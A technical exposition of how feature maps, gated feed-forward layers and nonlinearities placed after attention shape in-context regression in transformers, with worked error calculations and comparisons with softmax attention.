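$$\hat y=c\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\;\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x).$$

This is one gradient step from $w=0$ for the model $w\cdot\phi(x)$. It is also a functional gradient step with the reproducing kernel $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which here is $x\cdot x'+x_{(1)}^2x_{(1)}'^2$. The exponential kernel has infinitely many features, and training the score matrix only adjusts their inputs. In a feed-forward layer, training chooses the features themselves, but there are finitely many and they stay the same for every prompt.

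A single gradient step is still limited even when the features are good. If the labels equaled $x_{(2)}$ instead, the same layer with $c=\tfrac12$ would predict only half the correct value, because only one context example has a nonzero second feature. Each further layer would halve the remaining error.

### Tasks that share their features

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a feed-forward layer followed by linear attention can perform this gradient step, and tested the combination on sine waves. Each task was a function $a\sin(x+\rho)$, with the amplitude $a$ drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 5 and the phase $\rho$ between 0 and $\pi$. Each prompt had ten examples with inputs between −5 and 5. The model mapped each token to 40 numbers, passed them through a feed-forward layer with 160 hidden neurons, and applied one linear attention layer.

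They compared two versions of this model. In one, they trained all the weights. In the other, they fixed the attention layer to be a gradient step and trained only the layers before it. Both versions started from the same random weights in the shared layers. The two versions reached about the same loss, and their predictions were similar before and after the attention layer.

The sine waves look like a hard nonlinear family, but they need only two features:

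$$a\sin(x+\rho)=(a\cos\rho)\,\sin x+(a\sin\rho)\,\cos x .$$

Every task is linear in $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The phases make $a\sin\rho$ positive, so the average task is $1.62\cos x$ and the best starting prediction isn't zero. The feed-forward layer can supply this prediction because it processes the label slot along with the input. Processing them together also means that a context example's features may depend on its label, so the experiment is a less clean test of regression on $\phi(x)$.

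*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) studies such families in general, where all tasks share one fixed representation $\phi$ and each task applies its own linear function to it. The paper constructs transformers whose first layers compute $\phi$ and whose later layers perform ridge regression on the result, which can be much more accurate than one gradient step. On the sine waves, with ten examples and exactly the features $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, one well-tuned gradient step from zero would still leave an error of about 9% of the signal's variance, whereas least squares would leave none.

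A construction assumes that $\phi$ is already in the weights. *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (2024) analyses how training changes the features, treating the hidden neurons as a continuous distribution. The gradient depends on the covariance between the learned features and those the tasks use, so if the two are uncorrelated, the gradient is zero even though the error is large.

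For example, let $u$ and $v$ be uncorrelated features with variance 1, and let every task be a multiple of $u$. Suppose the model has a single feature, $u\cos\alpha+v\sin\alpha$, and the attention layer always uses it as well as possible. The share of the variance left unexplained is $\sin^2\alpha$. At $\alpha=90°$ the feature is useless, yet the slope of the error with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. A slight change of angle in either direction makes the slope nonzero, so this point slows learning but doesn't stop it unless the model starts exactly there.

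### Polynomials from gated layers

The feed-forward layers of many recent language models contain a gate, which multiplies two transformed copies of the token coordinate by coordinate. Polynomial features require these products. Haoyuan Sun, Ali Jadbabaie and Navid Azizan used the simplest such gate in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, where each new feature is the product of two linear functions of the input. Without such a layer, linear attention can't outperform linear regression, however many layers it has.

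The tasks are random quadratic functions of $d$ Gaussian inputs, with an independent standard Gaussian coefficient for each term. Such a function has $\binom{d+2}{2}$ terms, including the constant, or 15 when $d=4$. If the token vectors are large enough to hold all of these terms as features, one gated layer can compute them and one linear attention layer can take the gradient step.

Sun and colleagues give the resulting error as $\frac{(d+2)(d+1)+d}{2n}$, which seems too small. For $d=1$ the formula gives $3.5/n$, but calculating the error directly for a step preconditioned by the inverse feature covariance gives $64/n$. The error still vanishes on long prompts. Relative to the size of the labels, it is roughly the number of features divided by $n$, so the prompt length has to grow in proportion to $d^2$ to keep this ratio fixed.

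If the token vectors are too narrow, some features are missing and the error stays above a floor however long the prompt is. According to the paper, each missing feature adds at least 1 to the expected squared error, so the floor would be at least 3 for a width of 12 with $d=4$. A direct calculation gives a floor of 2.3, compared with a mean squared label of 23. The floor is below 3 because the constant and the squares overlap, so a layer can drop one combination of them with little added error. The floor applies to every kind of feed-forward layer, since attention can only combine the features it receives.

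Extra depth can make up for limited width. The label slots store residuals, so a model doesn't need all its features at once. One block can multiply every coordinate by $x_{(1)}$ and fit the products, and the next can do the same with $x_{(2)}$, overwriting the first products, and fit what is left. This is block-coordinate descent, and it needs a width of only $2d+1$, or 9 instead of 15 for $d=4$. Sun and colleagues tested models of width 12 on prompts with 200 examples. With both three and four inputs, the gated models had much lower error than a six-layer linear transformer, and deeper gated models did better. They learned the four-input tasks even though the 15 features don't fit into 12 slots.

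Adding layers also raises the degree of the features. A gated layer that multiplies quadratic features gives terms up to degree four, and each further layer can double the degree again. To test whether trained models build higher-degree features this way, Sun and colleagues trained ten-layer models on ten-term cubic functions of four inputs. They compared ordinary models with models whose gated layers could read only the original inputs, which limits them to quadratic features. The ordinary models had clearly lower error. The restricted models still improved with more examples, as expected if they were fitting the quadratic part.

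### A nonlinearity after attention

The feed-forward layer can also come after attention. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares the two orders on the same tasks, in which each label is a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma_\star$ of the input's projection onto a direction that changes from prompt to prompt. One model applies fixed polynomial features and then linear attention. The other applies linear attention to the plain inputs and then passes its scalar output through a learned function.

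When the learned features come before the attention, the model must estimate a coefficient for every feature, even though a single direction determines them all. With $d=20$, there are 20 features of degree one, 209 of degree two and 1,520 of degree three. Gu and colleagues proved that, with ample training data and varied tasks, learning the degree-$k$ part of the target requires a prompt length of order $d^k$. The error therefore falls in stages as the prompt grows. When the learned function comes after the attention, the model only has to estimate the direction, and a prompt length of order $d$ is enough for all degrees.

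This shortcut works only if $\sigma_\star$ has a linear part and is the same for every task. Without a linear part, linear attention can't find the direction. In the three-point example, the attention layer outputs 0 for every query, so any function applied afterwards gives every query the same output. The tasks must share $\sigma_\star$ because the learned function stays fixed after training. Applying the features before attention allows a different combination of them in each prompt.

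The better choice also depends on the training data. Gu and colleagues predicted the errors with the replica method (the non-rigorous technique Duranthon and colleagues also used), and simulations closely matched their predictions. The model that applies the function last usually needed fewer training prompts. The model that computes the features first could do better on tasks it had trained on, if there were few of them and training was long enough.

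### The cost of imitating the exponential

A designer could also choose features that reproduce $\exp(x\cdot x')$, so that linear attention with a denominator would behave like softmax attention. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) contrasts the polynomial kernel $(1+x\cdot x')^p$, which has an explicit finite list of features, with kernels that need infinitely many. The exponential kernel needs infinitely many, so any finite list can only approximate it.

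The simplest list comes from cutting off the power series at degree $p$. The features are then all products of at most $p$ coordinates, suitably scaled, and there are

$$\binom{d+p}{p}$$

of them. Larger scores need a higher $p$, because the largest term of the series for $e^s$ is near the $s$-th power.

Random features are an alternative whose number doesn't depend directly on $d$. Draw $m$ vectors $\omega_r$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and set

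$$\phi_r(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\exp\!\big(\omega_r\cdot x-\tfrac12\|x\|^2\big).$$

The inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ then equals $\exp(x\cdot x')$ on average, and every feature is positive. The variance of this estimate divided by its squared mean is $(e^{\|x+x'\|^2}-1)/m$. When the key equals the query and their score is $s$, the exponent is $4s$.

The table gives the number of features needed to compute the weight of such a key to within 10%. For random features, "within 10%" means a standard deviation of 10%.

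| Score | Degree of the series | Series features, $d=5$ | Series features, $d=64$ | Random features, any $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 2,145 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 8 | 1,287 | $1.2\times10^{10}$ | $4.9\times10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 14 | 11,628 | $1.0\times10^{15}$ | $2.4\times10^{19}$ |

When each sine is paired with its matching cosine, random Fourier features give the exact weight for a key identical to the query, so only the other tokens' weights have errors. With $m$ pairs, each unrelated token's weight is off by about $0.7/\sqrt m$ times the matching token's weight, however large the scores are. If the values are independent with variance 1, keeping the combined error from $n$ such tokens below 10% takes about $50n$ pairs, which need more memory than storing the $n$ tokens.

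These counts are for features chosen without regard to the data. *LUNA* (2025) makes the feature map learnable while keeping the kernel positive semidefinite and the running time linear. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) proved how many learned features are enough under certain conditions. They build each feature from small tanh networks, one per input coordinate, and multiply the outputs together with a gate. Their target functions depend on the context through a Gaussian kernel whose sensitivity to the $l$-th most important coordinate falls at least as fast as $l^{-\theta}$.

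The number of features then depends on how fast the sensitivity falls, not on an exponent that grows with $d$. In the most favourable case, with $\theta$ just above 2, cutting squared error a hundredfold takes about 3.2 times as many features. Liu and Zhou found a similar decay in Qwen3-8B, a softmax-attention language model. The singular values of the product of its query and key matrices, which measure how strongly each direction affects the score, fall almost exponentially. Attention heads that depend on only a few directions would be closer to the table's $d=5$ column than to its $d=64$ column.

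The theorem's setting is quite different from in-context regression. The context contains inputs without labels, so the model has to infer the task from how the inputs are distributed, and a further neural network follows the attention. The guarantee for learning from data assumes $N$ training prompts with $N^3$ tokens each, so a thousand prompts would need a billion tokens each. Liu and Zhou propose using their features to convert trained softmax models to linear attention, but they have not tested the conversion.

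### A target outside the features

A model with learned features can learn only the part of a new task that those features can express. With plain inputs, the only features are the coordinates, and *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* shows that the nonlinear part of the target acts like extra label noise. For the target $\sin(u)$, with $u$ standard Gaussian, the linear part accounts for 85% of the variance. The other 15% remains as error however many tasks, training prompts or context examples the model gets. The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations with 64-dimensional inputs agreed with it.

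The same happens with richer features. Suppose the inputs are points on the unit circle at angle $\theta$, training has produced the five features $1,\cos\theta,\sin\theta,\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$, and a prompt has 50 evenly spaced examples. One suitably preconditioned gradient step gives the least-squares solution, so the layer fits any linear combination of the five features exactly. But if the target is $\cos3\theta$, the layer predicts zero everywhere, because $\cos3\theta$ is uncorrelated with all five.

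Softmax attention on the plain inputs has no such gap, but its width can be wrong. With scores $\beta\,x_i\cdot x$, it multiplies each wave by a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for faster waves. The table compares the two methods. Its middle columns give the error without label noise, as a share of the target's variance, and the last column gives the variance added by label noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

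| Method | Error on $\cos\theta$ | Error on $\cos3\theta$ | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the five features | 0% | 100% | $0.10\,\sigma^2$ |
| Softmax attention, $\beta=1$ | 31% | 97% | $0.03\,\sigma^2$ |
| Softmax attention, $\beta=4$ | 1.9% | 50% | $0.07\,\sigma^2$ |
| Softmax attention, $\beta=4$, five layers | 0.0% | 3.0% | $0.14\,\sigma^2$ |
| Softmax attention, $\beta=100$ | 0.0% | 0.2% | $0.35\,\sigma^2$ |

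A window that is too narrow ($\beta=100$) mainly lets in noise, which a longer prompt reduces: doubling the number of examples halves the values in the last column. A window that is too wide and a missing feature both leave an error that more examples don't reduce, but depth can reduce the error from a wide window. When each softmax layer smooths the residuals of the one before, five layers with $\beta=4$ reduce the error on $\cos3\theta$ from 50% to 3%, because the exponential kernel gives every wave some weight. More gradient steps on the five features don't reduce the error from a missing feature, because the residual is uncorrelated with all five and the gradient is therefore already zero.

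Adding $\cos3\theta$ and $\sin3\theta$ to the features would eliminate the regression's error on this target, apart from the error due to noise. That would be $0.14\,\sigma^2$, the same as for the five softmax layers. But the model can't add these features from the prompt. It has to be trained on tasks that contain the faster wave, whereas a softmax layer can learn a suitable width from tasks of any shape that are about as steep and noisy as this one.
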